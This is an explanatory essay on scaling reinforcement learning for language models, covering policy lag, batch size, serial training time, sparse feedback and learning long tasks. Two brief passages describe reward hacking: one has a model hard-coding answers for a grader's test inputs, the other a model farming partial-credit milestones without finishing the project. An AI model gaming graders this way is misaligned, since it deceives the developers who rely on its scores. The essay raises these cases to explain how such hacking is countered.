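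**Loss of variety.** RL makes successful answers more likely, so the model may settle on a few approaches and stop trying others. The Nvidia team found that making the model choose unlikely tokens more often during rollouts only delayed the problem. Letting updates raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more than usual worked better, as did a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. But the penalty grew as training continued until it held back learning, so the team periodically replaced the old copy with a newer one.

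Variety isn't a reliable guide to progress, though. In the ScaleRL experiments, it fell in every run, and almost identically with small and large batches, even though large batches gave better results.

In ScaleRL's experiments with the default batch size, training usually broke down when 10–15% of rollouts hit the length limit before finishing. Interrupting long rollouts with an instruction to give a final answer made this less common, and more precise arithmetic and a more robust loss function also helped. Restarting from a checkpoint is less dependable. With one loss function, it rescued the 8-billion-weight model, but Llama 4 Scout kept failing after repeated restarts.

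A model can earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing the task well. In the date function example, it might write code that recognises the dozen test inputs and returns the expected answers. Its training score would rise while its programming ability did not improve, and more training would reinforce the shortcut. *Scaling Up RL* favours programs that check answers over learned graders, which may reward politeness or unnecessary length. Programs have loopholes too, so developers need hidden tests and must fix the grader when the model finds a shortcut.

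Even when a model isn't cheating, rising scores on problems like those it trained on can hide a lack of progress on other problems. In the ScaleRL experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out problems from the training collection were still rising.

### Whose ceiling is it?

The ScaleRL formula applies to a fixed model and set of training data, so the study's ceilings can move if the model, method or tasks change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found something similar across released models. On some tasks, the best scores soon settled at a level that depended on model size, but in mathematics the ceiling kept moving as newer models came out.

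Part of the flattening also comes from how researchers measure progress. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the model would keep improving on harder problems. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided such a limit by comparing game-playing agents with one another. The agent that scored higher on a level won that match, and the team calculated Elo ratings from the results, as in chess. In one game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the previous agent about 80% of the time. The Elo trend predicted results well for runs with up to 100 times more compute, while trends in average game scores didn't. These were small networks that learned a game from scratch, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL task follows such a law.

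This evidence doesn't establish a ceiling for RL in general, but it does show that a run several times longer may gain almost nothing if the model, method and tasks stay the same. A year of useful RL would probably be split into stages, like Nvidia's eight, with harder problems and better settings introduced along the way. Whether that approach could sustain a year of progress is unknown, because the published experiments used models that are small by frontier standards and mostly relied on fixed sets of problems.

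## Can more chips make up for less time?

A developer that wants to fit a year of RL into three months could try using four times as many chips. This speeds up the work that can run in parallel, but not the steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.

### What can run in parallel

The rollouts in a batch can all run at once because none depends on another. In the date function example, 100 tasks with eight rollouts each make 800 rollouts. If a machine can handle 80 at a time, one machine needs ten rounds to finish the batch and ten machines need one. An eleventh machine would be unused. Scoring and most of the work of computing an update also run in parallel. Each chip computes how a few of the rollouts should change the weights, and the chips then combine their results.

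Machines can't generate different parts of a single rollout at the same time, because the model chooses each token after processing the ones before it. If the model runs a program and needs the result, the rollout can't continue until the program finishes. Running more rollouts in parallel doesn't make any one of them finish sooner, although faster generation does.

Updates also have to happen in sequence, because each one changes the weights that the previous one produced. The next rollouts should come from the new weights or fairly recent ones, because rollouts from a much older version show which choices worked for a model that has since changed.

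### The minimum serial time

Suppose every rollout must use the latest weights. The machines start a batch, wait for its longest rollout, compute an update and start again. If the longest rollout in each batch takes time τ and the run needs N updates, the run takes at least N × τ.

A developer can shorten this by allowing some policy lag, which is how many updates old a rollout's weights are when the trainer uses it. Suppose the trainer accepts a lag of up to seven. Update 108 can then use only rollouts that started after update 100 or later. If one of them takes time τ, update 108 can't happen sooner than τ after update 100, so at most eight updates fit into each period of length τ. With a maximum lag of k, the limit is k + 1 updates, which gives

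minimum serial time ≈ N × τ / (k + 1)

This formula is derived from the definition of policy lag rather than taken from a publication. Chengxi Taylor of the RL company General Reasoning made the same point in words in a 2026 conference talk, AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons*. She said that in her company's experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally fine, but that rollouts lasting weeks would exceed that limit and leave the GPUs idle.

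The formula assumes that every batch contains a rollout of length τ, that the developer has enough chips to run the whole batch at once, and that computing an update takes no time. It also assumes that each rollout uses a single version of the weights. The table shows the result for several cases.

| Longest rollout | 1,000 updates, no lag | 1,000 updates, lag of 7 | 7,400 updates, lag of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
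| 1 hour | 42 days | 5 days | 39 days |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 125 days | 2.5 years |
| 30 days | 82 years | 10 years | 76 years |

A thousand updates is a plausible number for a long run, but published runs vary widely. INTELLECT-3 used about 600, the original ProRL run about 2,000 and the longest ScaleRL run 7,400. None of these models trained on tasks that took close to a day, so nobody knows how many updates such tasks would need.

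The formula also gives the maximum rollout length for a run that must end by a certain date. Under the 8.6-month opportunity-cost limit, a developer that spends three months on pretraining has about 170 days left for RL. With a lag of seven, 1,000 updates would fit only if the longest rollout took less than about 33 hours. For 7,400 updates, the maximum would be about four and a half hours.

Current runs probably take much longer than their minimum serial time. INTELLECT-3's longest rollouts had 65,536 tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, such a rollout would take 22 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for tools. Senghaas and colleagues discarded rollouts that spanned more than eight versions of the weights, so each update would have to take at least 2.7 minutes for the longest rollouts to be kept. At that rate the whole run would take 27 hours. It actually took about ten days,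 at 25 minutes per update.

On these assumptions, the team could have used about nine times as many chips, or roughly 4,400, before reaching the serial limit. Any more would have been idle unless the team also increased the batch size.

### Using larger batches to make fewer updates

Extra chips can still save time if larger batches reduce the number of updates. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues gave the standard explanation in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Each update relies on a sample of the model's behaviour, so its direction is partly noise. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the developer can take a larger step. Once little noise is left, a larger batch uses more compute to produce almost the same update.

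In their model, the number of updates needed to reach a given score with batch size B is

N(B) = N_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

N_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run of N updates with B rollouts each uses N × B rollouts in total, which equals N_min × (B + B_crit). As B shrinks, this total falls toward its minimum of N_min × B_crit.

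| Batch size | Updates, relative to N_min | Rollouts, relative to the smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of B_crit | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × B_crit | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 × B_crit | 1.06 | 17 |

Well below the critical size, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates and adds few rollouts. Well above it, larger batches save few updates and require many more rollouts. Increasing the batch from the critical size to 16 times that size cuts the number of updates by 47% but takes 8.5 times as many rollouts.

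The critical batch size varies greatly between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues reported that batches were useful up to tens of thousands of images for image recognition and millions of examples for agents playing Dota 2. The critical size also tends to grow during training, because the remaining improvements are harder to distinguish from noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the effect in a language model. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on about 4,900 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem and between 64 and 4,096 problems per update. Up to 1,024 problems (8,192 rollouts) per update, the model learned about as much per rollout with large batches as with small ones, so a batch 16 times larger needed about a sixteenth as many updates to learn the same amount. This pattern did not hold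 at 2,048 and 4,096 problems.

The study doesn't show whether those largest batches had reached a fundamental limit, because the team adjusted only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Tuning other settings might have extended the range. The learning rate adjustment mattered, since doubling the batch from 128 to 256 problems without it left the model needing 67% more rollouts to reach the same score.

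If ScaleRL's mathematics task behaved like Li's, its longest run could have used batches of 8,192 rollouts instead of 2,048 and made 1,850 updates instead of 7,400. With day-long rollouts and a lag of seven, that would reduce the minimum serial time from 2.5 years to about 230 days. However, this fourfold increase in batch size uses up the whole range in which Li and colleagues found that larger batches needed no more rollouts in total.

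Larger batches can save time even without additional chips, because chips generate tokens more efficiently when they work on many rollouts at once. Li and colleagues reached their target score up to 29% sooner with larger batches. In a separate experiment on another model, quadrupling the batch size made generation 2.29 times as fast on the same hardware.

Hard problems may limit the benefit of large batches. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared ways to split a fixed number of rollouts between more rollouts per problem and more updates. They used a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with 32 problems per update and no policy lag. On problems that the original model solved 30–60% of the time, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and levelled off at 512, although they tried up to 2,048. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the number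 levelled off sooner.

The researchers' explanation is that when problems are hard, many of the extra rollouts go to ones the model still can't solve, whereas more updates let it improve on the few it can solve and build from there. If this also holds for very long tasks, training on them would require both many updates and long rollouts, the combination that raises the minimum serial time most.

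However, a developer could also find that long tasks make productive use of more chips than short ones do. Taylor said that the noise in each update grows with the length of the rollouts, and noisier updates mean a larger critical batch size. The two arguments are compatible, since noise determines how large a batch can usefully be, while N_min depends on how many successive improvements the model has to make. Nobody has published measurements of the noise or N_min for tasks that take days.

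Some training methods add a critic, a second model that estimates how well an unfinished rollout is going. This reduces the noise, so smaller batches work better. But *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that an imperfect critic can also push updates in the wrong direction, and a larger batch can't correct that error. A critic may therefore reduce the number of chips needed without reducing the minimum number of updates. A critic also makes it possible to learn from a long rollout before it ends, which is more directly relevant to τ.

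### Generating rollouts during training

Allowing policy lag also helps developers keep their chips busy. In synchronous RL, the trainer waits for the generating machines to finish a batch, and those machines then wait for the trainer to produce new weights. In asynchronous RL, both work continuously, and the trainer uses rollouts from slightly older weights.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* compares two ways to divide work between GPUs that generate rollouts and GPUs that compute updates, usually 64 and 16 respectively. The first generates a large batch and then makes several updates from it, so the last update uses rollouts from weights that are several versions old. The second, PipelineRL, sends out new weights after every update, and the generating GPUs load them mid-rollout, as in INTELLECT-3. Both approached a similar performance ceiling, but PipelineRL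 needed less compute to get there because the GPUs spent less time idle.

The speed-ups reported for INTELLECT-3 and Frontis-MA1 were around twofold and came mainly from reducing idle time on a fixed number of chips. The serial-time formula allows an eightfold speed-up with a lag of seven, but only for a developer with enough chips to reach the serial limit.

If the developer loads new weights mid-rollout, each rollout no longer comes from a single version of the model. The minimum serial time stays the same if lag is still measured from the first token. But later tokens come from newer weights, so the average token is only about half as out of date as the first one. Training might therefore still work with a higher maximum lag, which would lower the minimum serial time.

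### How much lag is too much?

A lag of around eight often works. In the ScaleRL experiments, maximum lags of four and eight gave equally good results, and the longest run used a maximum lag of eight for all 7,400 updates.

But the same lag can ruin a run. *GAC* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics using GRPO with different lags. With no lag, training was stable. With a lag of eight, the model improved until about update 220 and then collapsed. With a lag of 16 it collapsed at about update 150, and with a lag of 32 at about update 130, and it didn't recover in either of these two cases.

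The difference probably lies in the rest of the method, including the learning rate. Lag is measured in updates, but the harm depends on how much the model changes during those updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between sending new weights to the generating machines. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that interval.

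More lag could stop saving time if the highest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the interval. An interval of eight updates means a maximum lag, k, of seven, so the interval equals k + 1 in the serial-time formula, N × τ / (k + 1). Suppose a run already uses the highest stable learning rate, and its progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all its updates. Doubling k + 1 would halve the learning rate and double N, the number of updates needed, so the serial time would stay the same. More lag would then save time only while the learning rate was below the stable maximum.

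Larger batches would run into the same problem. Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. The larger batch cuts the number of updates to a quarter, but under Song's rule the higher learning rate halves the permitted k + 1. The minimum serial time would therefore fall by half instead of three quarters.

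This calculation is a reason not to assume that the savings from lag and from batch size multiply. It isn't an estimate of what a frontier developer would lose, because it combines results from different models and Song's team deliberately left out the corrections for lag that many developers use.

Song and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that failed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before failure. A developer that tests its settings for 500 updates could therefore see steady improvement and still have the run collapse at update 2,000.

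Several newer methods try to make training stable at higher lags. Standard algorithms limit how strongly a token can affect an update once its probability has changed too much since the rollout. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes tightening this limit for older rollouts. A single limit strict enough to keep the oldest rollouts from having too much influence would slow learning from recent ones.

Developers can also make better use of the lag they allow. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting older rollouts slowed early learning, even without a collapse. It separates the lag that builds up while the model is generating a rollout from the lag that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Long rollouts make some of the first kind unavoidable, but better scheduling can reduce the second. Suppose the maximum lag is seven and each rollout waits for three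 updates after it finishes. Only five updates then fit into each period of length τ, and 1,000 updates with day-long rollouts take at least 200 days instead of 125.

### The slowest rollouts

In the formula, τ is the length of the longest rollout the developer keeps, so discarding the slowest rollouts can speed up training. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports how this worked in a series of programming runs with open models. In one run, on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, the system started more rollouts than it needed and stopped the unfinished ones once the batch was full, discarding 60% of those it had started.

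Discarding slow rollouts also changes what the model learns. If the longest rollouts come from the most difficult tasks, the model trains less on those tasks. The method is reasonable when a rollout is slow because the model is rambling or a machine has stalled, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to train on long tasks.

Another option is to pause a slow rollout and finish it in a later batch. Chen and colleagues tried this on programming tasks in which the model edits files in a sandbox. The system had to keep each sandbox running between batches, and a newer version of the model then took over files that an older version had half edited. They suspected this contributed to the run's low success rate. Pausing lets the other rollouts proceed, but it doesn't shorten the slow one, which is older by the time the trainer uses it.

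Even with these methods, the chips that computed updates spent much of their time waiting. They were idle 30% of the time in the run that discarded most of its rollouts, which used three times as many chips for generation as for training. In another run, which used equal numbers for each, they were idle 74% of the time. Without any waiting, these runs would have been about 1.4 and 3.8 times as fast.

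Slow generation caused only part of the idle time. In the run with 74% idle time, the model succeeded on every attempt at 55% of the problems, so those rollouts taught it nothing and the system filtered them out. The model also went from about 20 tool calls per rollout to 51 during training, which slowed generation. A developer can't set the ratio of generating chips to training chips once and expect it to stay right for a run of several months.

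More parallel rollouts also need more sandboxes. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous rollouts to 960 in a third run, some sandboxes failed and others took an hour to start. The cause was a limit on their account, and the provider later showed it could handle the load. In the same run, one rollout took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. If every batch contained a rollout that slow, 1,000 updates would take at least 87 days with no lag and 11 days with a lag of seven.

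### Data movement in very large runs

The time each update takes also limits how quickly a huge cluster can finish a run. When a developer divides an update among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic before it has to exchange data with the others. At some point, the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Each update has a minimum duration too, because the data must pass through the network's layers in order.

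Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled these effects in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They estimated that utilisation in a three-month run would start to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run at the time. A run above about 10³¹ FLOP would be impossible in three months even at low utilisation. They noted that larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers, could allow much larger runs.

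Performing 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days would take about 3.2 million chips at the chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier. The earlier example, three months of RL on 100,000 chips, used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times less, so this limit is unlikely to affect RL soon.

RL also suits large clusters better than pretraining does. Most of the chips generate rollouts, and machines working on different rollouts don't need to exchange data. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect ran each generating machine as an independent server and found that total output grew in proportion to the number of machines.

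The chips that compute updates have to communicate with each other, but RL batches can be large enough that the chips have a lot to compute between exchanges. If INTELLECT-3's rollouts averaged a quarter of the maximum length, each update would have covered about 67 million tokens, eight times as many as an Olmo 3 pretraining update.

The generating machines also need a copy of the new weights after each update. Sending a model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would take about 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. That is negligible when updates take 25 minutes, but it would equal a third of the time between updates if a developer used enough chips to make one every minute.

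## How can a model learn tasks that take days or weeks?

A developer that wants a model to do a week's work could have it attempt week-long tasks and score the results. If the only score is a pass or fail at the end, each score takes much more compute than on a short task. Redwood Research, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), guessed that a long rollout on a hard programming task costs $0.10 to $1 in compute, and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them per task. At the top of both ranges, the rollouts for one task cost $1,000. If they were 100 times as long and each token cost the same, they would cost $100,000, and the developer would still get 1,000 pass-or-fail scores. The minimum serial time would also grow 100-fold.

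This problem was the first of Dwarkesh Patel's two reasons for expecting RL to slow progress. Its severity depends on how much a model can learn from one result and whether it needs to practise long tasks.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares how many bits of information a model receives in pretraining and in RL. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

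Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of pretraining. It learns less once it can partly predict the text. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

In RL, a pass or fail gives at most 1 bit for an entire rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the standard formula for the average information is

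H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.95 bits at the date function's pass rate of 3/8, and only 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1% or 99%, so the model learns little when the developer could have predicted the result.

Ord assumed that a reasoning rollout is roughly 10,000 tokens long, because the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on each AIME problem. He guessed a million output tokens for the software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons.

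| Training | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | about 3 | – |
| RL, 10,000-token rollouts | at most 0.0001 | 30,000× |
| RL, million-token rollouts | at most 0.000001 | 3,000,000× |

The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model practising month-long projects would learn very slowly if it got only one bit of information from each.

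But the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful learning is. Much of what a model could learn in pretraining is worthless, such as the exact wording of a careless forum comment. Success or failure at a task, however, is nearly always relevant to that task. Suppose a model knows 1,000 ways to approach a kind of problem and only one is reliable. Identifying that one takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Learning the 1,000 approaches took far more information, but pretraining already supplied it.

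INTELLECT-3's RL run, for example, had about 600 updates of 4,096 rollouts each, or about 2.5 million rollouts. If each rollout was graded pass or fail, the grades supplied at most 2.5 million bits of information, or about 300 kilobytes. The model's scores in mathematics, programming and science still rose.

Ord acknowledges such limits to his argument and suggests that RL's inefficiency mainly affects the breadth of what models learn. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects RL to produce large gains in the areas developers train on, and fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he is right, developers would have to train models on each kind of long task separately.

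### Earlier estimates of the cost

Before reasoning models existed, researchers were already trying to estimate how much compute it would take to learn long tasks. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report that used the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains this as the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.

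Cotra measured the effective horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of data a person processes in a second, or three to four words when reading. The effective horizon is short for predicting text because the right answer comes immediately. It is longer when consequences take time to appear or when feedback is rare or noisy, so it isn't the same as the length of a task.

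Epoch AI's summary of the report gives her median estimates for three ranges, all assuming the algorithms of 2020.

| Effective horizon (subjective seconds) | Equivalent time | Training compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | up to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| 1 million to 1 billion | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

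Cotra assigned the remaining 35% to other ways of making the estimate and to the possibility that all the estimates were too low. Each range covers horizons 1,000 times as long as the one before and needs about 300 times as much compute. She considered the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested one part of this idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* by using RL to train small networks to label handwritten digits. The networks received a reward immediately after each correct label, but the researchers changed the algorithm so that it also credited the reward to earlier labels. The further back the credit went, the harder it was to tell which label had earned the reward. The researchers varied this distance, h, from 1 to 256.

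They showed that the noise in each update, measured by its variance, is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π reflects the noise from crediting the wrong actions. When h is 1, the bracket is zero and only Σ remains. When h is large, the noise grows in proportion to h. A developer can offset more noise with a proportionally larger batch, so the number of examples needed to reach a given score should be

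examples = a + b × h

The networks' results followed this straight line closely, though less so for short horizons and larger networks.

Whether longer horizons require many more examples depends on the size of a, the fixed part, relative to b. If a is 100 times b, increasing h from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the number of examples, while increasing it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number by roughly 50. Cotra had assumed that data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues agreed that this is true for long enough horizons, but didn't know whether realistic tasks reach that point.

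Their formula also implies that a longer task need not take more attempts, though each attempt takes more compute. If each attempt lasts for h steps, the number of attempts is a/h + b, which falls toward b as h grows. Wang (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, which proves that in environments with a limited number of possible situations, the amount of experience needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. That proof doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which faces far too many situations to list.

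The digit experiment leaves out a major difficulty of long tasks, which is discovering a rare sequence of actions that succeeds. The digits appeared at random whatever the network did. A model that attempts a week-long project may fail every time, and RL then has no success to reinforce.

### Getting more feedback from each attempt

One response is to score partial progress. If the score in the date function example were the number of tests passed out of 12, there would be 13 possible results, which could provide up to 3.7 bits of information. Partial scoring helps most when no attempt passes every test, because the algorithm can still favour attempts that passed nine tests over those that passed two.

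For a week-long software project, the developer could score milestones, such as whether the program runs or whether it can import the customer's data. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very precise score, which would limit how much this helps. With partial credit, a model may also learn to collect points for easy milestones and never finish the project, and each program added to check a milestone is another one the model can exploit.

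A critic can provide feedback between milestones by estimating the chance of success at any point in a rollout. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after the model redesigns a database, training can credit the redesign with the gain, whatever happens later. The developer can also use the critic's estimate in place of the final score, a method called bootstrapping, to update the weights before a week-long rollout ends.

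There is some evidence that critics work. Hilton and colleagues used PPO, which normally uses a critic, to train agents to play a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Ross Taylor of General Reasoning said in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* that his former team at Meta had used a critic to train Llama models. The team started the critic from a model that already predicted whether answers were correct. He reported strong results in mathematics, but the team never published them.

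A critic's errors may also build up over long tasks. It often learns from its own estimates for later steps, so a mistake about the end of a task can spread back through thousands of steps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes a possible case of this in offline RL, where a model learns from recorded behaviour instead of making new attempts. On long, complex tasks, neither larger models nor nine kinds of changes to the training setup helped much, and the researchers suspected that the length of the tasks was the obstacle. The experiments didn't involve language models, but they are a reason to doubt that a critic alone can make week-long tasks easy to learn.

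### Practising shorter pieces

A developer can also divide a long task into parts. Suppose a 20-hour project consists of 20 one-hour pieces, each with its own test. Twenty one-hour rollouts take about as much compute as one 20-hour rollout, but they provide up to 20 bits of feedback instead of one, and they can all run at the same time.

A model can do well on each piece of a project and still fail the project. If a project has 20 pieces and any failure ruins it, a model that completes each piece 95% of the time finishes 36% of projects. To finish 90%, it would need to complete each piece about 99.5% of the time. At that success rate, each rollout provides about 0.05 bits of information, so the last improvements in reliability take many rollouts. Someone also has to decide how to divide the project, which is one of the skills the model needs to learn.

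Starting from saved points partway through a task lets the model practise the later stages without repeating the earlier ones. The developer could save the sandbox 19 hours into a 20-hour project, make 100 copies and have the model attempt the final hour from each. That takes 119 hours of work, compared with 2,000 hours for 100 complete attempts. When the model can reliably finish from hour 19, the developer can start it from hour 18, and so on.

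This works only if the developer can copy the environment, which is easy for files and databases but not for customers or live markets. The midpoints may also differ from the situations the current model would create. Half-edited files may have caused a similar problem in Chen and colleagues' runs.

In a curriculum, the model begins with short tasks and moves to longer ones as it improves. Suppose it passes an hour-long task half the time and a day-long task 1% of the time. The hour-long task provides 1 bit of information per attempt and the day-long task 0.08. If compute is proportional to duration, the shorter task provides about 300 times as much information per unit of compute. As the model improves on short tasks, it may start passing longer ones often enough to learn from them.

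*Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's turn limit to match its current ability, instead of allowing the maximum from the start. Nvidia's ProRL run offers limited evidence for lengthening rollouts over time, because doubling the length limit near the end helped mainly on tasks other than hard mathematics.

A curriculum also requires tasks of every length, and long ones are expensive to create. Redwood Research calculated that $1 billion would buy a million training environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. It considered such spending reasonable for the largest developers, and they can reuse the environments in several runs. A shortage of long tasks is therefore more likely to delay training than prevent it.

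### Keeping track of a long task

Better feedback doesn't help if the model forgets what it did days earlier. Current models can process around a million tokens at once. At the General Reasoning talk, Ross Taylor's co-founder Chengxi Taylor guessed that years of work on a problem like Fermat's Last Theorem would correspond to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

Developers can already use compaction to let a model continue past the context limit. When the context fills up, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary in a fresh context. Chengxi Taylor proposes training this with RL too, so that the task score also rewards summaries that keep the right information. The model can also store notes in files and search its earlier work.

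Compaction makes long rollouts possible, but it doesn't provide more feedback about them. It may even make learning harder, because each summary is another decision whose consequences appear later. If the model leaves a customer's requirement out of its summary on Tuesday and fails the task on Friday as a result, the final score doesn't show that the summary was the cause.

### Transfer from short tasks to long ones

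Models would need the least training time if they could learn long tasks without practising them. The AI Futures Project argues that people already do this. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years without having practised twenty-year projects. He worked on one stage at a time, using skills that help with projects of any length, such as planning, organisation and learning new things. If models acquire these skills, they may need fewer new skills to go from year-long tasks to 100,000-year tasks than from one-second tasks to day-long tasks.

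People practise projects of intermediate length from childhood, and they learn from far fewer examples than models do. A model can't make up for this by training on more examples if each one is long. The AI Futures Project points out that a billion attempts at a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours.

Sean Goedecke suggests a simpler kind of transfer. In one well-known test, models that could solve any part of a long puzzle refused to work through all its hundreds of steps. He suspects that training on longer sequences of actions has since taught models not to give up. Persistence learned on hour-long tasks could plausibly help with day-long ones, but he offers this as a pet theory. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved performance on an unrelated task, BoxNet. This is better evidence that skills transfer, but it concerns transfer between subjects, not from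 short tasks to long ones.

### What happened to time horizons

Models kept getting better at long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

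METR also warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements, and that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually work much faster than people, so the rollouts behind these gains may have been far shorter than the time horizons.

Models may do even better on tasks that are easy to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research estimated that horizons on such software tasks were around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and considered more than 100 times plausible. It had expected about four times. Some of this gap may reflect how people define the length of a task. Searching a large program for security flaws could take one person months, but many people could search different parts at once, so the task doesn't require months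 of dependent steps. The gap also fits Patel's concern in one respect, since models are doing best where feedback is easy to get.

The growth in time horizons is consistent with longer tasks taking more compute to learn. Sixfold growth in nine months equals about 11-fold a year. If the training compute needed were exactly proportional to the length of the tasks, a developer would need 11 times as much effective compute each year. With compute growing 4-fold a year and software improving 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold. RL compute grew even faster while it was catching up with pretraining compute.

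This comparison is rough, because software may not improve at the same rate for RL, and a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily need twice as many tokens. But it still suggests a simple answer to Patel, which is that longer tasks can reduce the reward signal per FLOP without slowing progress if developers increase effective compute quickly enough to compensate. That will be harder if compute growth slows.

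Results so far also suggest that a model can do a long task without training at an equally long effective horizon. Cotra's median estimate of training compute for horizons between 17 minutes and 12 days was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, over a hundred million times the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest training runs in early 2025. Today's models, trained with far less compute than she estimated, complete many software tasks that take people hours. This isn't a fair test of her forecast, which concerned transformative AI built with the algorithms of 2020. She also underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. But models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, where feedback is immediate, and this probably leaves much less for RL to teach.

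### Answers to Patel's question

Patel received more than 600 essays and published three winners, but none of the three answered the question about RL. They covered how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money, what countries outside the AI supply chain should do, and how AI labs could become profitable. Other writers posted answers on their own blogs.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* gives most of the credit to pretraining. Its author argues that RL only helps a model reach a ceiling that pretraining sets, and that major improvements such as Claude 3.7 and Opus 4.5 came from new base models. Better data and well-designed products such as Claude Code also contributed. Larger and better-pretrained models reached higher ceilings in the ScaleRL and chess experiments, which supports the importance of pretraining. But if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on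 the same base model, new pretraining can't explain the large improvement between them.

Goedecke mainly suggested that laboratories had become much more efficient by fixing mistakes. Redwood Research had already given reasons to doubt that this could have a large effect. It estimated that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. It also found it hard to imagine more than a fourfold gain from fixing a faulty run, because a developer could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems. Laboratories also keep making new mistakes as they move to larger clusters. Better algorithms are a more convincing source of efficiency, because the ScaleRL experiments measured a large improvement over GRPO.

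Redwood Research attributes much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 to better training environments, but regards them as one of many advances that together keep the trend going. *Why is AI still scaling?* similarly compares AI progress to Moore's law, which continued for decades because engineers kept finding different ways to improve chips. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any steady trend, so it does little to explain why longer tasks in particular haven't slowed progress.

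The best-supported answer is that RL compute grew very quickly from a small base while methods improved. Better pretraining also helped. Transfer from short tasks to long ones may have been just as important, but there is much less direct evidence for it.

### Skills that take months to show

Some skills, such as designing software that stays easy to change or choosing a research project that succeeds, show results only after months, so a short task can't test them directly. A developer could ask an expert to rate a design as soon as the model produces it, but the model would then learn what impresses the expert, which may not be what works a year later.

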